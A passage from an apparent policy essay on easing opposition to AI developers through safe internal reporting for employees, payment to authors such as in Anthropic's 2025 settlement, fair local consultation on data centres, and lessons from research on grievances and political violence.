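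Employees who can report a danger safely have less reason to leak or sabotage anything. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. The California law of 2026 protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Evidence from other industries suggests that such channels help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reporting systems at more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with heavier use later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The study covered misconduct in general, so it doesn't show that these channels prevent leaks by people who think all AI should be public.

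Payment and consent would address the main complaint of many artists in the Glaze survey, and perhaps of many writers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, as SFist reported. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement concerned pirated copies and didn't give authors a right to refuse training on lawfully purchased books. Nobody appears to have measured whether such payments make people less likely to poison their work.

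The evidence for local consultation is somewhat better. Jeremy Firestone and colleagues surveyed people who lived near American wind turbines and found that those who thought the planning process had been fair were more favourable to the project. This may partly be because people who like a project are quicker to call its approval fair. A hearing also has to be able to change the result. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed local politicians who had approved a data centre, according to The Week's *AI*, which gave angry residents a lawful remedy, but only after the approval.

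Research on terrorism gives some support to reducing grievances. Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth studied Israel's actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer attacks, while repressive ones had no clear effect or were followed by more. That was a long conflict between organised sides, so the finding may not apply to a few isolated people who attack AI companies. Better hearings or payments would not satisfy someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because that person wants a limit on the technology itself, which only governments can impose on every developer.
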